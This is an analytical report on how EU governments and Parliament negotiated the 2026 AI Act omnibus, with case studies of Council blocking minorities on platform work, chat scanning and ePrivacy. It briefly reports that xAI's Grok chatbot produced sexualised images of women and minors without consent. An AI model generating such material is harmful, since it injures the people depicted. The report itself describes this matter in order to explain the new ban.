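On 18 November France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. The Commission published its AI and data omnibuses the next day, so the summit came too late to shape either text. The AI proposal tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the rules would apply by 2 December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The first draft thus gave Germany the delay it wanted, with four months more for stand-alone systems than it had asked for.

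### What 21 governments wrote

Cyprus took over the Council presidency in January 2026. It handled the file in a group of the ambassadors' close aides, the Antici Group, and not in the telecommunications working party that had negotiated the AI Act. The governments commented in writing on two compromise texts. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes 226 pages of replies to the first. Twenty-one governments replied to the second by late February, in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Among their requests in the two rounds were these:

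| Issue | What governments asked for |
|---|---|
| Start of the high-risk rules | Denmark, Ireland: fixed dates; Greece: December 2027 for all systems; Czechia: August 2028; Austria: fixed dates, with fines possibly starting later |
| Commission guidance | Denmark: at least six months before the rules apply |
| National supervisors | Germany: more time to name them, or a standstill before the Commission takes late states to court; Ireland: consider this |
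| Registering systems that their providers consider not high-risk | Most governments: keep the duty in a simpler form; France: abolish it |
| Training staff to use AI | Belgium, Spain, France, Malta, Estonia: keep companies responsible; Austria, Poland, Bulgaria: move at least part of the task to governments and the Commission |
| Using sensitive data to find bias | Sweden: accept the Commission's text; Poland, Austria, Portugal, Luxembourg, Latvia: tighter limits or clearer safeguards |
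| Ban on sexual deepfake tools | Spain: add one; Belgium, Ireland, Slovenia: support with conditions; Finland: no new bans in this law |

In their comments, governments did not consistently support or oppose regulation. France, which had led the resistance to model rules in 2023, was now the only government that wanted to abolish the registration duty, but it also wanted companies to stay responsible for training their staff. Estonia, which usually favours light rules, also wanted companies to keep that responsibility.

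The ambassadors agreed on the Council's negotiating mandate on 13 March. It set fixed start dates, which most companies and governments preferred to a start that depended on the Commission. According to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, the mandate addressed the overlap between the AI Act and product-specific laws only by requiring the Commission to issue guidance that would keep the burden down.

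### Spain's ban on sexual deepfake tools

Spain used the omnibus, a law meant to loosen the AI Act, to add a ban to the Act. Its proposal followed a scandal over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which had produced millions of sexualised images of women and minors without their consent. Belgium agreed with Spain's aim but did not want it to delay the omnibus. Finland objected that new bans would push the law's adoption closer to August, and that companies needed certainty well before then.

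Ireland and Slovenia supported Spain but asked for careful drafting, and the March mandate included the ban. According to MLex's *Common position on AI Act changes endorsed by EU countries* (2026), governments also agreed at the last minute to let police generate synthetic child abuse images to infiltrate paedophile networks.

The Parliament wanted a ban too, so the negotiators only had to settle how far it should reach. Under the compromise draft of 17 April, a provider breaks the ban by selling a system intended for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also breaks it by selling a system from which people can foreseeably get such material without significant technical changes, if the provider fails to take reasonable and effective safety measures. A system is not illegal just because it can produce a realistic nude image,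 since almost any capable image generator can.

The second case matters more for companies such as xAI, whose products have many legitimate uses. Under the draft, a provider is also not excused because users need special prompts or repeated attempts. The draft lists possible safeguards, including training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. It does not cover cartoons, images made with the person's explicit consent or edits that do not make an intimate picture more explicit.

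The ban probably made the omnibus easier to accept for governments uneasy about weakening the Act. In a statement printed with the Council of the EU's *Adoption of the legislative act* (2026), Belgium later called the ban a precondition for its support.

### Two laws for one machine

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), who speak for European trade unions, describe a forklift that uses AI to detect an imminent collision and brake. When a worker steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person and does not brake. Afterwards nobody can tell whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

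Under the AI Act of 2024, such a braking system could be high-risk if it was a safety component of the product and the product fell under a safety law that requires an outside assessment. Annex I of the Act lists these safety laws in two sections. For the twelve laws in Section A, which cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices, manufacturers must meet the AI Act's requirements as well as those of the product law. For the laws in Section B, such as those on aircraft, the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes rules under those laws.

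Parliament's late-March mandate moved all twelve laws from Section A to Section B. Manufacturers' main complaint was double regulation. The machinery makers' association VDMA called the omnibus the "last chance" to prevent it, according to PlasticPortal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy*. The technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE estimated that a typical small or medium-sized manufacturer would spend up to €600,000 on duplicate work in the first year, and its director put the total unnecessary costs at up to €31 billion. Both estimates come from an interested party and concern rules that no manufacturer had yet had to follow.

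Opponents answered that the product laws did not contain the same rules. TÜV AI.Lab, which belongs to German testing companies, found that 11 of the 12 laws had no requirements specific to AI, as DIGITALEUROPE (2026) acknowledges in its reply to critics. Testing companies earn money from assessments, so they have an interest in the outcome, but anyone can check the finding against the texts. The Machinery Regulation is probably the exception, since it requires outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour.

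*Simplification Without Deregulation*, an undated non-paper by Denmark, Slovenia and Spain, makes the fullest case against the transfer. It argues that Section B suits products such as aircraft because a public authority has to authorise them before sale. Most machines reach the market on the manufacturer's own responsibility or after a check by a private body. Moving machinery to Section B would therefore remove the AI Act's duties without requiring a public authority's approval instead.

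The three governments compared the two laws' requirements for a manufacturer's quality management, the internal procedures that keep its products safe:

| Topic | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not specified | Covers the whole life of the data |
| Monitoring after sale | Register of complaints | A monitoring system |
| Accidents and faults | Immediate corrective action | Corrective action and reports of serious incidents to authorities |
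| Stage covered | Manufacturing | Development of the AI system |

The unions' forklift example falls into these gaps. A manufacturing rule can ensure that each forklift has the right brake, but the fault may lie in training images that showed too few people partly hidden by boxes.

The non-paper also used industry's argument about standards against industry. The Commission had justified the delay by saying that the AI Act's standards were not ready, but writing separate AI rules for each product law would require new standards, with their own mandates and timetables.

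Much of the complaint about double assessment could have been resolved without taking machinery out of the AI Act. The Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a note sent to ambassadors on 17 April, contained a presidency proposal to state that AI in a machine does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor. A company that proved its machine's safety by following standards could continue to do so. Manufacturers would still have to follow two laws, which would be hardest for small firms without a legal department. But the remaining burden consisted largely of the AI Act's extra protections, so the two sides were disagreeing about whether machines needed them.

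### Spain on both lists

Before the Parliament had settled its position, ten governments, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, asked the EU to clarify how the AI Act overlaps with machinery law and to set more realistic deadlines, according to Digital Watch's *EU faces renewed pressure to ease industrial AI rules*. Those five are the EU's most populous countries, so an observer could have concluded from the signatures that Germany was close to a majority.

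In its paper, though, the group asked for clarity, which could mean a guide, a narrower definition or a full exemption. The group split once the Parliament proposed the exemption. *EU countries maintain diverging views on AI Act interplay with sectoral laws* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that on 1 April, Germany and Italy supported the Parliament's plan while many other governments warned of legal uncertainty. The Commission also opposed changing the framework.

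Ten governments opposed the transfer in April: Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Spain. Spain was on both lists, but its position was consistent because it wanted the Commission to explain how the two laws fit together and wanted both to apply. Its digital minister, Óscar López, said Spain favoured "simplification, but not deregulation", as quoted in Agence Europe's *AI omnibus*.

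Agence Europe's list of opponents, published on 5 May, also includes Hungary. Denmark, the Netherlands, Slovenia, Spain and Portugal opposed removing this rule, although they wanted fewer rules in general and belong to the D9+, whose ministers had asked for an ambitious omnibus the previous October.

The opponents appear to have influenced the presidency's text. The non-paper suggested asking the standards bodies to work out when AI Act requirements are needed to complement product laws, "with integrated testing procedures". The presidency's note of 17 April includes the same proposal, in almost identical words, as one of four options for the ambassadors. The non-paper is undated, so its signatories could have taken the wording from the presidency, but the presidency wrote in its note that its package drew on suggestions from some delegations.

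The note set out five concessions to the Parliament that would keep the products in Section A. One was a narrower definition of "safety component", which would exclude AI systems that only made a machine more convenient or efficient. If these concessions were not enough, the ambassadors could choose a further option. The last and most generous, Option D, would move "some sectoral laws, for example the Machinery Regulation" to Section B.

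In the same document the presidency wrote that there was "no support in the Council" for moving all twelve laws, although Germany and Italy did support it if Bertuzzi's report was accurate. Two days before Chancellor Friedrich Merz made his public promise on industrial AI, the presidency had already identified the concession that would end the dispute.

### Germany's route through the Parliament

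At the opening of one of the world's largest industrial fairs, in Hanover on 19 April, Merz said that industrial AI needed more regulatory freedom than consumer AI (Reuters, 2026). He promised to push, where possible, to "exempt industrial AI from the current regulatory straightjacket". Siemens, which exhibited at the fair, told Politico that the reform had to stop double regulation.

The note did not persuade the ambassadors when they discussed it later that week. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU countries take position on AI Act changes ahead of crunch-time negotiation* that most governments opposed moving the AI rules into product laws but were flexible about which systems count as high-risk. Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the Council was deliberately heading for open conflict with the Parliament.

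Germany had stronger allies in the European Parliament. Merz's Christian Democrats belong to its largest group, the European People's Party (EPP), which wanted lighter rules for every industrial sector. The liberal Renew group wanted broad exemptions for industrial AI and AI sold between businesses, and the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists wanted relief for systems without a safety function. Digital Watch calculated that the three groups together came close to a majority. The Parliament's two lead negotiators were Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the EPP, and Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew.

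Germany had lost in the Council, but it could count on the Parliament's negotiators to demand what the Council had refused. It could succeed without a majority of governments at the start if enough of them gave way at the end.

Merz's own coalition was divided. The day before the trilogue, the Social Democrats in Germany's parliament sent their party's members of the European Parliament a letter with "VERY URGENT!" in its title. Henning reported on it for Euractiv, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The Social Democrats asked them to oppose any weakening of the AI Act's common rules, predicting that it would leave gaps in protection and help foreign companies more than European ones. CADE's *German coalition split emerges over proposed changes to EU AI rules* adds that the Social Democrats were especially worried about consumers.

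The letter gave the Parliament's Social Democrats an answer to the claim that German industry, and so Germany, wanted the exemption, but it did not change Germany's position in the Council. Brando Benifei, who had negotiated the original Act for the Social Democrats, warned that the transfer would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics".

Negotiators met in Strasbourg on 28 April but failed to reach a deal after 12 hours, according to Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026). Bracy reports in *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* that talks broke down at around 2 a.m. over the transfer from Section A to Section B. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, called it "a German EPP coup together with the far right". Kokalari replied that the Council had to show it was serious about cutting overlapping rules.

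Both sides had already agreed on the new dates, but these would become law only as part of a complete deal. Without one, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems would start on 2 August, with no standards to follow. The governments that opposed the transfer also wanted the delay. In February the ambassadors had expressed a "clear wish" for a swift agreement so that the law would pass in time.

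The failed trilogue therefore put more pressure on the Council than on the EPP. The EPP could say it was fighting for industry, while governments would have to answer to companies and to their own unprepared authorities in August. The EPP also took a risk, since industry wanted the delay at least as much as the exemption. If the Council had held out until June, the EPP might have accepted guidance and a narrower definition.

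### Why ten opponents were not enough

The ten governments that opposed the transfer in April could not have blocked a new mandate by themselves. With the population shares for 2026, they held:

10.86% (Spain) + 4.21% (Romania) + 4.02% (Netherlands) + 10.12% (Austria, Denmark, Greece, Latvia, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia) = 29.21%

To block a text, the ten states needed more than 35% of the EU's population or a total of thirteen states. Adding Hungary, with about 2.1%, would have brought them to eleven states and roughly 31.3%, short of both thresholds. Adding Poland instead, with 8.29%, would have brought them to 37.5%, enough to block any text that moved machinery.

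Changing the mandate was nearly as hard for the other side. If Hungary voted with the ten, sixteen governments remained, with about 68.7% of the population. The presidency needed at least fifteen of them. It could lose one small state, but not Germany, France, Italy or Poland, the four largest supporters it needed.

Germany's success therefore depended on governments that had no strong view on machinery. DIGITALEUROPE had recognised this by 31 March, when it listed the claim that most member states were "neutral or opposed" among the criticisms to answer. The neutral governments mattered because they wanted the delay and were not committed to keeping machinery in the Act. France and Poland had also signed the earlier paper asking for clarity on machinery law, so they could defend a limited transfer more easily than one covering all twelve laws.

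Germany helped by narrowing its request. At a meeting of telecommunications ministers in Cyprus on 30 April, its state secretary for digital affairs, Markus Richter, recommended moving only industrial regulation out of Section A, which was close to Option D. Opponents could then tell voters that medical devices, toys and lifts would stay under the AI Act, while the EPP could still show German manufacturers a result.

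The ambassadors were due to prepare the next trilogue on 6 May, the same day it took place. Shortly after 4 a.m. on 7 May, the negotiators reached a deal that included the machinery transfer. The ambassadors approved the deal on 13 May, according to Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026). In April the governments had refused to move any product law, but within three weeks they accepted the presidency's fallback.

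Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that Germany voted for the deal, although it had hoped for more. Germany got more than the delay it had asked for in its October paper, but Bracy's summary of the deal doesn't mention two of its other demands, new criteria for systemic risk and an end to the fundamental rights assessment.

### What became law

The Parliament approved the agreement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

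| | Commission, November 2025 | Council, March 2026 | Parliament, March 2026 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and policing | When standards are ready; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | When standards are ready; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 |
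| Machinery | Stays under the Act | Stays, with guidance | Moves to Section B | Moves to Section B |
| The other eleven product laws | Stay | Stay, with guidance | Move to Section B | Stay; the Commission can limit overlaps |
| Sexual deepfake tools | No new ban | Ban | Ban | Ban from 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI content by systems already on sale | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 November 2026 | From 2 December 2026 |

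The Commission must now write AI-specific health and safety requirements into the Machinery Regulation by delegated act. For the other product laws, it must decide by 2 August 2027 whether some AI Act requirements can be limited where a product law protects people at least as well. The presidency's April draft used implementing acts for these limits, which national officials control in a committee. The final law uses delegated acts instead, so the ten opponents in the Council would be as unable to block a weak act as the opponents of nuclear power were in 2022.

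In a statement for the Council's minutes, the Commission said it was "deeply concerned" about the deadlines for its new tasks. It feared that a single date would turn a permanent way of removing overlaps into a one-off exercise. None of the ten opponents added its own statement to that document.

The law also expands the AI Office's role to include supervising AI systems whose developer made the underlying model, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Council's mandate left exceptions for national authorities, including those that supervise police, border control, courts and banks.

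The governments tried to define the Office's powers closely in their mandate, and the April compromise simplified the text. Under the April draft, the Office could enter company premises, copy records, demand access to AI systems and impose fines, much as a national authority could. The Parliament wanted national authorities to be able to step in when the Office did nothing, while the Council preferred to give the Office sole responsibility. Here the governments were defending central enforcement, contrary to their reputation on technology law.

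### Simplification or a gap in protection?

In *AI omnibus* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE called the deal a "major win" for manufacturers but complained that medical device makers still face two overlapping laws. CCIA, another technology association, considered the delay the "bare minimum" and saw little real simplification. Siemens and ASML had called for the machinery exclusion, according to a Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Kai Zenner, who advises the German EPP member Axel Voss, welcomed the changes but described them as minor steps that leave the EU's digital laws inconsistent, Bracy reports in *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*.

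Consumer and rights groups objected to the same provisions for the opposite reason. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, welcomed the return of the registration duty but warned of "dangerous loopholes" and of later delegated acts that could weaken protection further. Amnesty International and eight other groups asked the Parliament and governments to reject the whole law, arguing that it would encourage industry to use each new omnibus to reopen hard-won rights.

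Ståhl and Romani describe a two-year "limbo" for workers, because the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Most of that wait comes from the general delay to the AI Act's rules, not from the machinery exemption. Under the 2024 Act, the rules for AI in products would have started in August 2027. They now start in August 2028 for products such as toys and lifts. If the Commission meets its deadline, forklift drivers will get AI-specific protection a year later than planned, at the same time as people who use those other products.

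The exemption's lasting effect depends on what the delegated act contains. It could copy the AI Act's requirements on training data, records and human oversight almost word for word. Manufacturers would then have one law to follow, and workers would lose little. But the Commission's task covers health and safety, so duties such as entering systems in the EU database or assessing discrimination may disappear. The unions add that technical standards, which manufacturers can use in the meantime, cannot create protections that the law does not require. They also fear that an even narrower definition of "safety component" would put systems like AI-supported braking outside the high-risk category.

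Industry has further chances to widen the exemption. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of medical device law, which DIGITALEUROPE sees as the solution for that sector. The Commission said in June that the omnibus does not affect this proposal. It is also reviewing how the EU's technology laws fit together, and policymakers expect this "Digital Fitness Check" to bring broader changes to the rules for industrial AI.

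## When do blocking minorities hold, and when do they break?

The ten governments that opposed the machinery transfer in April 2026 never reached the blocking threshold. Other groups have reached it, with different results. One group opposed a directive on platform workers but collapsed within 24 days in early 2024. Another held up a law on scanning private messages until it won its main demand in November 2025. A regulation on confidential communications stalled for eight years, although the governments never formally rejected it.

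### Platform work: four governments with none to spare

In December 2021 the Commission proposed a directive for people who work through apps, such as food couriers and Uber drivers. It would let them claim a legal presumption that they are employees, which the platform would have to disprove. Eunews puts the number of platform workers at nearly 30 million.

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, but the Council rejected it on 22 December. Belgium took over the presidency in January and agreed a lighter text with the Parliament on 8 February. It left each state to define when the presumption applies, instead of setting one standard for the whole EU. On 16 February France signalled that it would vote against even this version, while Germany, Greece and Estonia said they would abstain, according to Brave New Europe. Using the 2024 shares in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU,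 Euratom) 2023/2827* (2023), the four held:

18.72% (Germany) + 15.11% (France) + 2.31% (Greece) + 0.30% (Estonia) = 36.44%

The four states could block the directive only together. Without Estonia, which has 1.4 million people, the other three would still have held 36.14% of the EU population but could not have blocked it, even though Germany and France have 152 million people between them.

Belgium put the directive to the employment ministers on 11 March, which Eunews called the last chance before the end of the parliamentary term. Estonia and Greece voted in favour. In total, twenty-five governments approved the directive, France voted against and Germany abstained (Table.Media, 2024). The Council formally adopted it that October.

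The two small states made no public demands in return for their support. They acted "in the spirit of compromise", according to the Euractiv report reproduced in *EU countries adopt platform work directive* (Cazenave, 2024). Table.Media heard of no side deals with either. According to Freshfields, the ministers approved the February agreement, so neither government won a change to the text in the intervening weeks. Agence Europe reported that Greece's minister, Domna-Maria Michailidou, still had doubts because many platform workers have jobs in tourism.

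The voting rule probably explains much of Greece's decision. Belgium's minister, Pierre-Yves Dermagne, credited Estonia and called Greece's support a "last minute surprise", which suggests that Estonia backed the law first. After that, Greece could no longer stop the law and could only join the losing side in public. Estonia's reasons are harder to establish. It had little at stake compared with France and Germany, and if it had kept blocking the law, it would have taken part of the blame for ending more than two years of work.

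### Scanning private messages: the minority that held

In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order online services to search for child sexual abuse material and for grooming, in which adults approach children online to abuse them. Critics call the plan "chat control". The hardest question was how to treat services such as WhatsApp and Signal, whose end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. A provider can search such messages only by checking them on the user's phone before the app encrypts them, a method known as client-side scanning.

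Providers could already choose to search unencrypted messages for abuse material, because a temporary 2021 law exempts those that do so from the confidentiality rules of the EU's 2002 ePrivacy directive. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo currently run such searches, according to the journalist Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

Countries that usually ally on digital policy split over scanning. Jungle World listed Spain, Hungary and the Scandinavian countries as supporters of broad scanning and Poland and Austria as opponents, which put members of the D9+ group on both sides. According to a Bundestag paper, Germany decided in April 2023, after long hesitation, to oppose any duty that would weaken encryption.

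Belgium tried to get a Council mandate in June 2024, three months after its success on platform work. Its text limited scanning to photos, videos and links, and asked users to agree to it. Brussels Signal (2024) named Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Austria and Luxembourg as opponents and noted that they could not block the law alone. They held 33.25% of the population. Politico's Goujard (2024) also expected Czechia to oppose the text or abstain, which took the group just over the threshold:

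33.25% (the five) + 2.40% (Czechia) = 35.65%

Belgium took the vote off the agenda on 20 June. Hungary, the next presidency, proposed limiting compulsory scanning at first to images that investigators had already identified. On 12 December 2024 ministers from ten governments refused that version too, according to Brandstätter (2024) in *EU law on online child sexual abuse material remains stuck*.

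The opponents had to explain their positions in public, and the Global Encryption Coalition's *European Union Member States Speak Up for Encryption* quotes seven of them. Luxembourg cited the Council's legal service, which had warned that the scanning orders would amount to indiscriminate surveillance and might be struck down by the EU's Court of Justice. Slovenia made the same legal point. Austria cited its parliament's objections, and Poland cited its own "bad experiences" with breaches of the privacy of correspondence. Germany's representative argued that the law would put millions of people under general suspicion.

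Poland then took over the presidency and proposed keeping scanning voluntary and making the exemption permanent. Sixteen of the 27 governments saw no "added value" in this, according to heise online's *Surveillance*. Their number alone was enough to block the proposal, so by early 2025 each side could stop the other's text.

### Denmark's failed vote and the mandate of November 2025

Denmark revived the proposal for compulsory scanning when its presidency began in July 2025. The proposal would have required services with a high risk of abuse to look for both known and new material. Ministers were due to decide on 14 October.

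A week before, heise online's *Spahn* named Germany, Poland, Austria and the Netherlands as the blocking minority and warned that it would collapse if one of them left. With the 2025 shares in the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2024/3231* (2024), these four had only:

18.49% (Germany) + 8.33% (Poland) + 4.01% (Netherlands) + 2.02% (Austria) = 32.85%

They needed at least one more government, and Czechia's 2.42% of the EU's population would have been enough. No other single government could have replaced Germany. The seven governments that had explained their refusal in December 2024 represented 35.89% of the population, but only 17.40% without Germany, and adding France would not have brought them to 35%.

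The German government had not agreed on a position. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, a conservative, seemed open to Denmark's plan, while the Social Democrats rejected it. Then Jens Spahn, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, said they would not accept scanning people who are not under suspicion. The Social Democratic justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, called such scanning taboo in a state under the rule of law, according to heise online's *Minister of Justice*. Denmark told the ambassadors on 8 October that its text lacked support, and the vote did not take place.

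On 30 October the Danish presidency dropped compulsory scanning. It wrote in a Council of the EU note that the possibility of a compromise that included such a duty seemed "exhausted". It proposed deleting the five articles on scanning orders and making the exemption for voluntary scanning permanent. It also proposed asking the Commission, through a review clause, to consider later whether compulsory scanning was necessary and feasible.

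Time was short because the temporary exemption would expire on 3 April 2026. On 5 November the Commission described the situation to ambassadors as a race against time, according to *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), a translated German report. A week later Denmark asked officials to raise only their absolute red lines, according to a second leaked report, *LEWP Meeting 12 November 2025* (2025).

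The Council agreed its mandate on the CSAM Regulation on 26 November. Online services would have to assess how far abusers could misuse them, national authorities could order illegal content removed or blocked, and a new EU centre would handle reports (Pingen, 2025, *CSAM Regulation*). Germany, which had stopped compulsory scanning, welcomed the permanent exemption.

Statements in the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2026) show that other governments were unhappy for opposite reasons. Hungary accepted the mandate but said it brought no real progress for children. The Netherlands refused to support it because a permanent exemption would end the regular review of whether scanning is worth its risks. Italy objected to mass scanning by mostly non-European companies without proper checks, and wanted a national authority to supervise them. The Netherlands and Italy held 17.24% of the EU's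 population. Adding Poland and Czechia would have brought them to only about 28%.

### ePrivacy: eight years without a rejection

The Commission proposed the ePrivacy regulation in January 2017 to replace the 2002 directive. It would have extended the confidentiality of phone calls to messaging services, limited what providers could do with data about who contacts whom, and let people set their cookie preferences in the browser. The Commission wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. The Parliament had agreed its position by October 2017.

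Member state governments took until 10 February 2021 to agree on a negotiating mandate for the ePrivacy Regulation. Some thought the drafts too weak on privacy. Others thought them too strict for telecoms companies, or for publishers that depend on advertising, and several wanted to be able to make providers store communications data for the police. Each new presidency rewrote the text, winning over some governments and losing others. In November 2019 the ambassadors rejected a Finnish draft, but the proposal simply passed to the next presidency. Germany failed to get a mandate in the second half of 2020, and Portugal, the ninth presidency to handle the proposal, succeeded.

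No published vote shows which governments held up the regulation, so their combined share of the EU population can't be calculated. They didn't need a common position, because a government that wanted more privacy and one that wanted less could both withhold their votes from the same draft and leave the presidency short of a majority. Since a first reading has no deadline, nobody had to formally reject the draft.

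The delay continued after the mandate. Talks with the Parliament began in May 2021 and made little progress, partly because the governments insisted on keeping room for data storage and national security. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, because it expected no agreement and the text was out of date.

The old directive therefore remains in force. Its confidentiality rules have also covered messaging services since December 2020, so providers that scan messages need an exemption. The data omnibus brought back the browser-level cookie choice.

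### What held the groups together?

The table below compares the line-ups on platform work and message scanning. The last column lists each government whose departure alone would have ended the blocking minority.

| File and date | Governments withholding support | Share of EU population | Who could have ended it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform work, February 2024 | Germany, France, Greece, Estonia | 36.44% | Any of the four |
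| Platform work, March 2024 | Germany, France | 33.83% | No blocking minority |
| Scanning, June 2024 | Germany, Poland, Netherlands, Czechia, Austria, Luxembourg | 35.65% | Any except Luxembourg |
| Scanning, December 2024 | The same six, Slovenia and three others | At least 36.12% | Unclear without the other three names |
| Scanning, October 2025 | Germany, Poland, Netherlands, Austria and others | More than 32.85% | Germany; perhaps others |
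| Scanning, November 2025 | Netherlands, Italy | 17.24% | No blocking minority |

Population margin only partly explains whether a blocking minority holds. The platform work group had a larger margin than the scanning group of June 2024, but it broke and the scanning group held. The platform work group had so few states that Belgium could end it by winning over a country with 0.30% of the EU's population, whereas on scanning Belgium needed one at least as large as Austria. The minority on data flows also depended on one wavering member, Spain, and failed when Spain changed its position.

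The commitment of a blocking minority's least committed member seems to matter more. Austria's minister answered to a parliament that had already objected, and Germany's leading politicians had promised voters that they would not allow scanning without suspicion. Greece and Estonia had only abstained, so they could change sides without breaking a promise. Novak found that governments avoid public no votes for fear of blame, and a vote against a child protection law is among the most awkward. Seven governments still explained theirs on camera, and would then have had to explain any change of mind.

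Public attention explains Germany's position better than it explains the rest of the group's. The German debate was loud in the week before Denmark's planned vote, and Spahn's statement left Dobrindt little room to manoeuvre. The published record has nothing comparable for Czechia, whose votes the group needed just as much. In December 2024, its minister only asked for more discussion of encryption.

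Legal objections helped blocking minorities hold because a presidency could not easily satisfy them with a small concession. Belgium asked for users' consent and Hungary narrowed the material to search for, but neither change addressed the complaint that the law would affect people under no suspicion. On platform work, by contrast, a presidency could adjust the strength of the presumption until enough governments agreed. The ministers mainly cited the EU's Court of Justice. Austria mentioned its constitution, but none of the seven cited a national court judgment.

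Germany was a dependable blocker in both cases because its governing coalitions were divided. When its ministries cannot agree, Germany usually abstains, which helps to block a law. In March 2024 it abstained on the platform work directive, as it had before, because the liberals in the government opposed it. In October 2025 it still had no common position on scanning. But a blocking minority with a reliable large member can still fail if its smallest member leaves, as happened to Germany and France.

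Presidencies ended two of these disputes by rewriting the text, but offering a rewrite did not always work. In early 2025 Poland offered much of what Denmark offered that autumn, and most governments rejected Poland's offer. By the time Denmark made its offer, it had tried and failed to win agreement on compulsory scanning, and the exemption was five months from expiring, compared with more than a year when Poland made its offer. Denmark had also wanted compulsory scanning itself, which may have helped because its allies had little reason to suspect it of giving up too early.

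Delay usually favours the side that can accept the existing law. Opponents of compulsory scanning could accept it because voluntary scanning would continue while the exemption lasted. Supporters faced a date after which providers might have to stop even voluntary scanning. On ePrivacy, almost every government could accept the old directive, and the proposal stalled for eight years. Delay worked against the ten governments that resisted the machinery transfer in 2026, because they needed the law before August.

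The platform work directive doesn't fit this pattern. If it had failed, Greece and Estonia would have kept their national rules unchanged. But waiting became harder for them because, with the elections three months off, another abstention would probably have looked like killing the directive. They would then have shared responsibility with France and Germany for a fight that mattered more to those two countries.

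### The scanning law in December 2026

Governments had hurried to agree the mandate because the exemption was due to expire, but it lapsed in April 2026 with no permanent law in place. On 23 July the Council approved a new temporary exemption, with Hungary voting against and Belgium abstaining, according to the Council of the EU's *Entwurf einer Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (2026). It runs until 3 April 2028.

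Negotiations with the Parliament have stalled over who may be searched. Meister explained in June, in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026), that the Council wants services to be free to scan all users, while the Parliament wants compulsory searches of suspects only. The Parliament also insists that a judge approve the searches and that they cover only known material. Rudl reported in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026) that the sixth political trilogue, in late September, brought no agreement on private chats.

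At least nine governments want providers to be able to look for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November summarised by the privacy community anoni.net in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). France and Hungary called grooming a red line. The cable also describes an Irish plan to involve the leaders of the Parliament's political groups because the Parliament's negotiators would not change their position. Ireland denied having contacted the group leaders, Rudl reported in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (2026).

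Negotiators had provisionally agreed to exempt encrypted messages from scanning, but Ireland has since proposed dropping the explicit protection for them in the rules on voluntary scanning, Reuter reports. The German Bar Association warns that this could permit client-side scanning. The blocking minority of 2024 and 2025 defeated compulsory scanning but then split over voluntary scanning, so it has no common position on this proposal.

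The ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the next trilogue is due on 8 December. In Berlin the interior ministry supports voluntary scanning of everyone, while campaigners are urging Hubig to make sure that Germany votes against it. If the two ministries cannot agree and Germany abstains on a final deal, it could find itself beside the two governments that objected in November 2025. With the 2026 shares, they would have:

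18.47% (Germany) + 13.19% (Italy) + 4.02% (Netherlands) = 35.68%

Any fourth government would complete a blocking minority. Italy and the Netherlands voted for the temporary law in July, so they probably object to a permanent exemption without new safeguards. Ireland could try to win them over with an end date or a supervising authority.

Governments on the other side could also block a deal that followed the Parliament's model. France, Spain and Hungary together hold 28.15%, and at least nine governments want the widest scope. Neither side has much reason to hurry while the temporary law is in force. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control* that Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, does not intend to work on the file. He campaigns against the law and relies on one unnamed source, but inaction by the presidency would be enough to delay the file.

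## Where can AI safety advocates have the most influence?

Advocates of strict AI rules have no vote in the Council or the Parliament, so they can change a law only by persuading someone who drafts it, votes on it or enforces it. Research on lobbying is more encouraging than most campaigners would expect, but much of it is old, and none of it proves that lobbying caused a result.

### Who wins when firms and citizen groups disagree?

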